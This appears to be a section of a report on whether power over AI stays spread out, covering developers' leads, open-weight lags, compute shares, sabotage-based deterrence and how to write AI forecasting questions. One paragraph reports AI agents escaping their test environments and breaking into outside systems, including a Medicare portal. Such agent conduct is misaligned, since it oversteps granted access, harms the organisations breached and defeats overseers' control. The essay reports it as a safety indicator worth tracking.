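The simplest measure is the first developer's lead over the second. In the *AI 2027* scenario, rivals are three to nine months behind the leading company. In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that the real lead among the top American companies was closer to zero to two months. One reader objected that it no longer made sense to call any company the leader, because different companies were ahead at different things.

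The lead also changes quickly. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on October 23 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9 and that it scored 174 against Astra's 169. Eight points on this index have recently corresponded to about four months of progress, so Anthropic went from a tie to a lead of roughly two and a half months in under three weeks. The average lead over a year would be a better indicator than any single reading.

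These scores cover only public models. A company that kept its best model for its own research could have a much larger lead than the scores show, and its lead would matter most in that case. METR saw unreleased models at Anthropic, but measuring a lead would require the same access at two companies.

### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. This keeps power spread out in a way that is hard to reverse, because a developer can't take back a model that thousands of people have copied. The best open-weight models are also Chinese, so their lag behind the best closed models gives a rough idea of how far China is behind.

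Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a public closed model first reached its score. On December 3, 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released on November 4. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so the answer to whether it was under 90 days would have changed around December 1, even though Kimi itself hadn't changed. Question-writers should therefore specify the lag at release, or an average.

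The choice of test matters even more. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the institute's findings, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in hacking ability in October 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, even unintentionally, so the private figure is probably closer to the truth. Dan Wang's November 2026 essay for Freedom Frequency, *America and China*, puts China's leading labs six to nine months behind America's, two to three times Raschka's figure for Kimi.

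Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, expects less of a gap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones can, but that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, the open models would catch up in

log₂(1.74) / (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 11 months

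This gives optimists about open models a prediction that could fail in the second half of 2027. Open models' lag on Epoch AI's general measure has not shrunk, which offers the optimists little support. But it hasn't grown much either, although Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicted that open models would find it much harder to compete.

### Who has the computing power?

Counts of computing power give a very different picture. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research, adds that the American share of new capacity reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips, but many of them are weaker models.

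Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, counted the cooling units visible in satellite images of one of China's largest AI sites, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated how many Huawei chips were inside. The site has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China is unlikely to close this gap soon with its own chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, calculate that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia, and don't expect it to catch up by 2030.

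The gap looks much smaller in electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts data-centre capacity at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China, a ratio of 2.3 to 1 instead of 7 to 1. Power is a poor measure of computing capacity because Huawei's chips do less computing per watt, but it shows how fast China could expand if it obtained better chips.

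The counts also miss some chips. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If a server with eight H100s cost about $300,000, $3 billion would buy 80,000 chips, roughly equal to Horinger's total. That's a lot for one Chinese company but wouldn't change the national totals much.

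| Measure | Source | Earlier value | Later value | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight lag in hacking | AISI | 6–10 months through most of 2025 | 4–7 months in 2026 | Converging |
| Open-weight lag in general ability | Epoch AI | About 3 months in October 2025 | About 4 months in May 2026 | Little change |
| US share of new computing capacity | 何 | 72% on average since 2022 | 78% in the first half of 2026 | Concentrating |
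| Share of capacity owned by five US companies | Epoch AI | 63% in early 2024 | 71% at the end of 2025 | Concentrating |

The first row comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The five companies in the last row, which Epoch AI tracks, are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

Models can converge in capability while computing power concentrates, because ideas are easier to copy than chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses this to explain how China could stay only three to six months behind with a fifth of America's computing power. Researchers change jobs, companies study one another's models, and American chips are divided among many competing firms. But a country with an equally good model may still be far weaker if it has fewer chips to run it on. Parrack's *Can the US Afford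 to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) argues that even if Chinese and American models were equally capable, the United States could run about nine times as many copies to work or to assist soldiers.

The result also depends on who counts as an actor. Economists measure concentration by squaring each actor's share and adding up the squares. The inverse is the effective number of actors:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

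Four actors with 25% each give N = 4. With 72% of computing power held by the United States and 10% by China, N can't be more than 1.9, however many countries share the rest. For companies, Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* gives Google, the largest owner, about 25%. If the other four of the five biggest share their 46% equally and everyone else is tiny, N is about 9. Whether the country or company figure matters depends largely on whether the US government can tell American companies what to do with their chips. Ownership also differs from use. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, so a few owners could in principle shut out two of the leading developers.

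Someone who predicts that power will stay spread should say whether they mean models, chips, companies or countries. Otherwise they can point to whichever measure is converging.

### Eighty quiet years

Stability is a disposition, like fragility, so calm alone doesn't show that a world of many AI powers is stable. It might be calm only because nothing has tested it yet, just as a fragile glass looks the same as a tough one until someone drops them.

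Statisticians have a simple way to show how little calm proves. Suppose a disaster has the same probability p each year, and n years pass without one. The highest p that would still produce such a record at least 5% of the time is given by

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, an event that hasn't happened in n years could still have a yearly probability of up to about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so 80 years of data can't rule out a yearly risk of up to about 3.75%. At that rate, there would be a 62% chance of nuclear war in the next 25 years. The true risk may be far lower, but showing that would take evidence other than the absence of nuclear war since 1945.

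Peace among the great powers is similar. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset calculated in 2018 that the relative peace since the Second World War would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it stood out statistically from the earlier pattern of wars.

The record for AI is much shorter. The world has had about four years of competition among makers of powerful chatbots, counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The approximation 3/n is too crude for so few years, but by the exact formula, four years without a disaster rule out only yearly risks above 53%. Those years also came before AI systems could do most of the things people worry about, so the risk may change.

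### What to watch instead of calm

Near-misses provide more information than disasters because they happen more often. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. Its captain reportedly wanted to fire, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

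Recording how far each incident went before something stopped it can help analysts judge whether the world avoided disaster through luck, as a pessimist might say, or because the safeguards worked, as an optimist might. Suppose a hundred incidents occur in a system with three safeguards, and ten get past the first, one gets past the second and none gets past the third. (These figures are invented, as are those below without a source.) If the third safeguard is about as good as the others, roughly one incident in a thousand would become a disaster. Counting only disasters would give zero in a hundred, which by the rule of three is consistent with a risk of up to 3% per incident. The lower estimate assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but one frightened commander or one flaw in shared software could defeat several at once.

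Several incidents of this sort happened in 2026. Parrack describes how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments over the summer and broke into Hugging Face, an Australian Medicare statistics portal and an app for parks in New South Wales. OpenAI has since notified more than a hundred organisations. According to a November 2026 report by the Australian publication Information Age, the Medicare breach took place in June but the government wasn't told until September. The length of this delay is a useful indicator. If companies tell foreign governments within days next time, the safeguards are improving. Australia is an American ally, so this was an easy test. We would learn far more from how Beijing reacted to an American agent inside a Chinese ministry, and whether the two governments investigated together or retaliated.

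Researchers can also test the system deliberately. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline experiment in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 studied Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users. It built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each. The researchers couldn't repeat this with Chrome. The open models available to attackers are several months behind the best closed ones, so a world with widely available AI can stay safe if defenders use those months to find and fix their weaknesses. If building an attack keeps taking less time than delivering a fix, wide availability itself makes the world less stable.

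Agreements between rivals are good evidence of stability only if somebody verifies compliance. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. The 1972 convention against biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it.

The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them. Satellite images wouldn't be enough for verification, because Cottier and Bye's 90% confidence interval for the Horinger site runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. A government could nearly quadruple a site's computing power without leaving that range. The indicator is whether either country allows foreign inspectors or tamper-proof meters into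 a working data centre. Continued access during a crisis over Taiwan would be even more informative.

### Would the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that a balance might last because each state would hold back, knowing that its rivals would sabotage its project if it seemed about to gain control of a superintelligence. The rivals would start with spying and cyberattacks and perhaps end by bombing data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think that it already roughly describes the position of the AI superpowers.

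The theory requires sabotage to work very reliably. Suppose a state that races for dominance gains G if it succeeds and loses C if its rivals stop it, which they do with probability q. Racing is worthwhile if

(1 − q) × G > q × C

If a prize is worth twenty times the loss from a failed attempt to win it, rivals have to stop such attempts more than 95% of the time to deter them. Nuclear deterrence is less demanding, because even a fairly small chance of losing several cities outweighs most prizes.

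Critics doubt that sabotage would be so reliable. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned in 2025 whether the proposed balance would be stable. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argued that states could miss a real breakthrough or attack over a false one. The measures above support him, because outsiders can see chips and buildings but not a better algorithm or an unreleased model. Defenders of the theory can reply that spies see more than the public does, and that governments could make the balance safer by agreeing on inspections.

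Parrack warns that leading American companies are not on track to protect their models from theft by a determined state. If China can steal a model, it has less reason to destroy the data centre where it was trained. Better security would therefore remove one of the things that keep power spread out, and might make sabotage more tempting.

### Many powers, and nobody in control

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes how a world of many AI systems could go badly without a war or coup. In this scenario, companies automate their management because their competitors do. Automated companies then trade mostly with one another, faster than people can follow, and gradually use up resources that people need to live. No particular system is to blame, and if one company refused to take part, another would replace it. Critch calls such a process "robust"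 and "agent-agnostic". Paul Christiano doubted that this would happen if each system faithfully served its owners, because the systems could warn people and help them coordinate.

Critch's world might look very stable by the measures in this section, because power stays spread out and there may even be fewer crises than before. We therefore need another observation to distinguish his account from deterrence. A good one would be what happens after major governments order a halt to some profitable but dangerous use of AI, such as letting agents manage companies without human directors. Deterrence depends on states being able to stop a project they fear. It would be supported if the practice ended for good, whereas Critch's account would be supported if the practice moved to other companies and countries within a year or two.

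A small test of this took place in 2026. Parrack notes that forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. In November, Anthropic's new model took first place on Epoch AI's index, so one company's setback didn't slow the industry for long. This is only weak evidence for Critch's view, because any competitive market would behave this way and no government had ordered every company to stop.

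### Does one actor win in the end?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "singleton" for a world with a single decision-maker at the top, which could be a government, a company or an AI system. People who expect a singleton think today's spread of power is temporary. AI Futures Project published an essay on how the head of an AI company could quietly take over the world. In another version, a group of allied states leads. Anthropic describes two possible versions of 2028, one in which democracies have a commanding lead and one in which China is close behind, and argues that tighter control of chips would bring about the first. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors.

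A short lead could become decisive if AI does the research. In *Why America Wins*, AI Futures Project estimates that a thousandfold increase in research talent would make progress only 25 times faster, because experiments also need computing power. But at that speed, a three-month lead would equal more than six years of ordinary progress.

Parrack gives a milder estimate that can be tested sooner. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If the two began level and couldn't copy each other, the American lab would do almost 23 months of its rival's research in a year. The Chinese lab's lag should therefore grow as AI takes over more of the work. If AI does most AI research by 2028 and Chinese models are still less than six months behind on private tests, the advantage in chips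 isn't turning into dominance. If they are eighteen months behind, that counts against the theory of a lasting balance.

Responses to a widening lead would also distinguish dominance from deterrence. Under deterrence, the leader should slow down, accept inspections or suffer unexplained damage, whereas under dominance the lead should keep growing despite rivals' complaints. But successful sabotage could look like an ordinary failed training run. Governments and companies would have to investigate such failures and publish at least some of the results before outsiders could count them as evidence for either theory.

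Dominance is easier to distinguish from the failure among many systems that Critch describes. Ordinary people lose control in both cases, but under dominance the effective number of actors should fall towards one, and somebody should be able to change the system's course by giving an order. In Critch's account, the number stays high and nobody can do this. An analyst could check whether any company or government can still change how an industry works once AI runs it with little human review. If one can and its rivals can't, power in that industry has concentrated, even if dozens of companies still appear to compete there.

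## Turning indicators into questions that forecasters can answer

The pace of AI progress is one of the few indicators for which the takeover theory and the view of AI as normal technology imply different predictions before anything irreversible happens. Using it requires a question whose answer supporters of both views will accept. Forecasting platforms have a procedure for writing such questions, and most of the difficulties with that procedure arise for this indicator.

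### From draft to score

A draft question such as "Will AI progress speed up by the end of 2027?" is too vague, because two people could both answer yes and expect very different things. METR measured the pace inside Anthropic, but the public can't see most of its evidence, so the question needs another source. One option is the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. Scores had recently been rising by about two points a month, and at that rate the best model at the end of 2027 would score about 28 points higher than Fable 5.2.

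A higher threshold makes a yes more impressive but less likely. The table compares three thresholds for someone who gives even odds to two theories: that AI will keep speeding up its own development, and that the gain will level off. (These probabilities are invented, as are those in later examples without a source.)

| Lead over Fable 5.2 | Chance if the speed-up continues | Chance if it levels off | Likelihood ratio of a yes | Uncertainty removed |
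|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 points | 85% | 50% | 1.7 | 10% |
| 40 points | 50% | 10% | 5 | 15% |
| 55 points | 15% | 1% | 15 | 6% |

The last column is the percentage of maximum VOI, and the middle threshold does best. The question could then read:

> On December 31, 2027, will the best publicly available model score at least 40 points more than Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index?

The wording compares two models because Epoch AI might recalculate the whole scale when it adds tests, which could make a fixed target of 214 easier or harder to reach. A model released on December 30 may have no score until January, so the rules could count every model released by the deadline but use the index as it stands two months after the deadline. The rules should also specify whether a model that only selected companies can use is "publicly available", and what happens if Epoch AI stops publishing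 the index. In that case, question writers usually either switch to a substitute source or annul the question, which means cancelling it without scoring anyone.

The writer then looks for false positives, where the answer is yes although the theory is wrong. Companies might tune their models to the tests in the index, or buy far more computing power. False negatives could also occur if companies kept their best models for their own use, or if the tests became too easy to show improvement. Better wording can't remove all of these problems, so the writer needs a second question, such as one about METR's next estimate of how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

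Even careful question writers miss edge cases. One question in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, was when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the survey closed on June 10, 2026, and two days later the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because both models had already been released. Withdrawing a model that people are using is arguably a stronger intervention than delaying one, so the rule excluded an event that most readers would have counted as a yes.

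Finally, the platform scores the forecasts. A common rule is the Brier score, which for a forecast of p is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecaster who believes the chance is q expects a score of

q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p²

A forecaster's expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when she reports the probability she believes (p = q). If she thinks the chance is 30% and reports it, she expects a score of 0.21. If she reports 10% to look sceptical, she expects 0.25, the same as she would get by answering 50% to every question.

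### Who settles the question, and what forecasters gain

On Metaculus, forecasters earn points and sometimes prize money, and staff check questions before publication and settle them afterwards. The prizes are small, with a $5,000 pool for the Fall 2026 cup (Metaculus, 2026), so most people presumably take part out of interest or for their reputation. Despite the staff's checks, about 8% of Metaculus questions are annulled, according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026).

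On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, anyone can open a question, and its creator normally decides the answer. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that Open Philanthropy commissioned, contrasts Manifold's "anything goes" attitude with Metaculus's preference for explicit, rigorous questions. The looser approach lets people ask questions that no official source can settle, but traders then have to forecast the creator's judgement as well as the event.

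Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that somebody is always gaming the resolution criteria on prediction markets and Metaculus. A trader who notices that a technicality will make a question resolve yes can profit by betting on it, and the price then reflects the question's wording more than the likelihood of the event it was meant to track.

On an expert panel such as LEAP, the researchers choose the participants, write the questions and decide how they resolve. Panelists have little reason to look for loopholes, and critics may not see the wording until the results appear. In a prediction market, self-interested traders often find a bad question within days.

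### Two specimens

Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* is a market on several claims from the scenario. Traders at one point gave "AIs can do everything taught by a CS degree" a 48% chance. When someone asked why this wasn't already true, the creator said it would require an established consensus that AI can fully replace a junior software engineer. That is a different claim, because an AI system could pass every exam in a computer science degree and still be unable to do a junior engineer's job, which involves much that universities don't teach. A consensus is also a matter of opinion, and the creator named no source for it. A better test would have been to choose a university and have its staff mark an AI system's work in every required course.

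Traders gave a 70% chance to another claim, that the leading AI company would have revenue of $45 billion in 2026. Three months after discussion of the rules began, the creator reread the scenario, asked three chatbots, which all agreed, and ruled that this meant the total from January to December, not the annualised rate at the end of the year. The reading is sensible, but the two figures differ greatly for a company that is growing fast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at around $65 billion in September 2026. The calendar-year total will be lower, because the company earned much less at the start of the year. If the leader was part of a larger corporation, the creator planned to use internal revenue reports, which outsiders usually can't see.

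"Mainstream narrative shift", at 62%, has no threshold or source. The creator refused to include questions that nobody could settle, such as whether OpenAI has a secret model that helps with its research. That was fair to the traders, but AI speeding up AI research is the core of *AI 2027*. Getting the revenue right would be weak evidence that the rest of the scenario is sound.

The Metaculus series has nearly the opposite problem. In August 2024 McCaslin and colleagues posted the ultimate question from their interviews with experts, "Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?" They also posted the four cruxes that had proved most informative and, for each crux, conditional forecasts of extinction if it comes true and if it doesn't.

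The ultimate question covers only the deadliest version of the takeover theory. If AI systems seized control and kept a few million people alive, or if people lost all influence but lived comfortably, the answer would be no. Someone who expects gradual disempowerment could therefore give the same low forecast as someone who expects nothing bad to happen. People could also disagree about whether "cause" covers a nuclear war in which an AI system gave bad advice. A second question about whether any human institution could still shut down the most capable AI systems in 2100 would separate some of these views.

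The conditional pairs are useful for comparing theories, but not for choosing a policy. Suppose forecasters think extinction is three times as likely if AI systems lock large numbers of people out of their money. This may be because lockouts are a sign of powerful and badly controlled AI, in which case a law against lockouts wouldn't make extinction much less likely. Alexander makes the same point about elections and the economy. If a bad economy helps the opposition win and then continues, the opposition's victory will predict a bad economy without causing it.

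Forecasters won't get much reward for being right about these questions. The series stays open until July 2100. Even after a crux resolves in 2030, Metaculus can discard only one forecast from each pair, and the other stays open for another seventy years. Using real money would make the problem worse. At 5% interest, a certain dollar in 2100 is worth less than three cents today, so there is little to gain from betting that humanity will survive. As in the bond market, a bet that pays only at extinction is worth nothing to the winner. Traders would have good reason to stay away whether they thought extinction was 20% likely or impossible, so the price would reflect neither view.

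### Benchmarks that vanish and measures that become targets

Many questions become impossible to resolve long before 2100. Epoch AI analysed a survey by the AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. One question asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from AI persuasion from medium to high. The median forecast was 40%, but in April OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, so the question could not be resolved. A company can always remove a category from its own risk scale. The question-writer could have avoided this problem by copying OpenAI's definition of "high" into the rules and naming an outside group to apply it.

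Benchmarks also saturate. When Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026, so the remaining six points can show very little of any further progress by 2030.

Small benchmarks are also unreliable because a few problems can change the score a lot. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was five problems out of fifteen, so the result beat the forecast by only three problems. Four earlier models had solved one each,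 covering three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before. Todd gives the score at the end of 2025 as 53%. The difference may be due to the benchmark's problems changing from quarter to quarter, so question writers have to specify which set counts.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. This has probably happened to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often puts it first when announcing a model, and that some people's job is to raise the score. The score may therefore rise faster than the ability it was meant to measure. A benchmark for a dangerous ability could have the opposite problem, since a company might prefer not to publish a high score.

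Forecasters in the AI Digest survey knew about both incentives, but this didn't help them much. Many expected companies to work hard to raise their SWE-bench Verified scores, and the median forecast of 88% was higher than the actual result of 80.9%. Many also thought companies would be reluctant to report progress on Cybench, a hacking test, and the median forecast of 62% was 20 points too low.

Goodhart's law will matter more if governments start to act on these indicators. If a 40-point lead on Epoch AI's index triggered an inspection, a company leading by 38 points would have a reason to hold back its next model. A partial defence is to draw the deciding test at random from a private collection after companies have released their models, since they can't tailor their models to a test they haven't seen.

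Low participation is a less dramatic problem. *Animal Futures tournament update* (2026) counted the forecasters on questions in several Metaculus tournaments in October 2026. The Animal Futures tournament's original questions had 48 to 71 forecasters each, while those in a global health tournament had 8 to 17. The Manifold market about *AI 2027* had a trading volume of only about 5,600 units of play money. When a question has ten forecasters, two newcomers who share an opinion can visibly move the median, and an observer might mistake the shift for a reaction to news. A platform should therefore show how many people changed their forecasts as well as how far the median moved.

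### Forecasting what other forecasters will say

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes a way to reward people for forecasts that nobody can check for decades. In reciprocal scoring, the organisers randomly assign skilled forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. A team that says 4% when the other team's median is 5% scores well and learns its score within days.

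This should encourage honest work if each team expects the other to study the evidence carefully, because a team's best guess about the other's answer is then its own careful answer. But if everyone agreed to answer 50%, they would all get perfect scores without reading anything. Karger and colleagues want ground rules that make such collusion and lazy guessing impractical. They also suggest attaching a reciprocal question to every long-range question, so that forecasters report both their own view and their guess about the others' views.

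The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards agreement rather than truth, and Karger and colleagues concede that it has "only intersubjective truth" to offer. Suppose a forecaster has good private reasons to put a risk at 20%, but knows that the other team hasn't seen them and will say 2%. She scores best by saying 2%, so the method rewards her for leaving out what only she knows. Karger and colleagues call reciprocal scores a silver standard and accuracy the gold standard, and would trust reciprocal scores only where they reduce noise or bias or help to predict real events. They say reciprocal and accuracy scores are highly correlated, at least in the short run.

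That correlation may not hold where skilled people share a blind spot. In 2022, superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance to the gold-medal result that AI achieved at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. Two teams of them would probably have predicted each other's forecasts very well and earned excellent scores. Organisers could reduce this risk by drawing the teams from opposing camps. Sceptics who can predict what worried experts will say at least understand the case for worry, though in the adversarial collaboration described earlier, understanding didn't bring the camps much closer.

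*AI safety forecasting questions* suggests a "resolution council", a group that gives its best judgement when no source exists. Similarly, one LEAP question asks whether, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. Relying on a panel's judgement makes questions about vague concepts resolvable, but the forecasts are easy to misread. Another LEAP question asked what percentage of panelists in 2030 would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of the previous few years. The average expert's answer was 23%, and the original report presented this predicted share as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

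A person's probability for an outcome can differ a lot from the share of the panel they expect to choose it. Someone might give rapid progress a 10% chance, but expect 80% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. The share they expect is then 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15% = 21.5%, more than double their own probability. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report after readers complained, but nobody can tell which question each panelist was answering. Asking for both numbers would have avoided the problem.

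### The record so far

The oldest large set of results comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that participants had given to the scores AI later achieved on three benchmarks: 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% from superforecasters, and 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% from domain experts.

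They made the opposite mistake about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. So assuming that technology in general moves faster than people think wouldn't correct these forecasts. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and one extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

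Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected much faster progress. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results Epoch AI gives.

| Question | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
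| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Where the table gives two starting scores, OpenAI's o3 model had raised the first one while the survey was still open.

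Respondents forecast benchmarks well but underestimated revenue about twofold, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI puts the correct figure at about $6.4 billion. Even from that figure, the many respondents who expected revenue to double or triple would have forecast at most $19.2 billion, which is too low because revenue grew 4.8-fold. Respondents also expected the public to worry more about technology than it did. Someone who forecast the benchmarks correctly could therefore still be wrong about how society would respond, which is what most theories of long-run outcomes are about.

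LEAP's forecasts have gone out of date quickly. In its eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, experts forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. In a separate survey in December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

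*Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* compares the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave in mid-2025 and spring 2026. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's ten-level scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. The average expert moved from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the panelists stayed within one level of their earlier answer. These changes are small after a year of results that beat most forecasts, but they would make sense if panelists think benchmarks are weak evidence of impact. The median expert now expects that if the panel ever agrees that AGI exists, it will do so by 2050.

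In more recent waves, experts give forecasts that depend on how fast AI progresses by 2030. The median expert gives a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Judging by these forecasts, the speed of progress is a good crux, although neither camp in the adversarial collaboration cared much about most kinds of capability progress. LEAP's "rapid" scenario may explain the difference, because in it AI matches or beats the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

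The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert in the survey's tenth wave expected rich economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 after rapid AI progress, compared with about 2% in recent decades. Forecasts of global life satisfaction hardly differed between the scenarios, so life satisfaction would be a poor indicator of which scenario we are in.

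### Does short-range accuracy carry over?

The 2022 tournament provides no evidence that the people who forecast best over three years deserve the most trust about 2100. Correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risk were all close to zero, so accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones.

This is at most weak evidence that short-range skill is useless over longer periods. Only 38 questions had resolved, many about rare events or slow trends, and the groups of participants differed so little in accuracy that there was little to correlate. But it means neither camp can currently claim to have the better forecasters.

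Similarly, in the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as people who expected them later. Epoch AI explains that two forecasters can predict the same benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean for the economy, so no number of correct benchmark forecasts would settle their dispute. Three members of the team behind *AI 2027* came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Their rankings are a good reason to listen to them about next year's models, but a much weaker reason to believe their account of what superhuman systems would do.

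Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the problem will get worse because the people with the best records earned them by extending trends in AI capabilities, while politics, culture and relations between states will increasingly decide what happens next. Those trends don't show, for example, how voters will react to a warning shot. Evidence from other subjects is more encouraging, but only over short periods. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that forecasts on about a million resolved questions from four platforms generally matched how often events occurred, with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. The longest questions ran for years, not decades.

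The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030 and should show whether accuracy over three years predicts accuracy over eight. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1. The result also depends on Bostrom's opinion alone, which he may not state.

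### Questions that machines write

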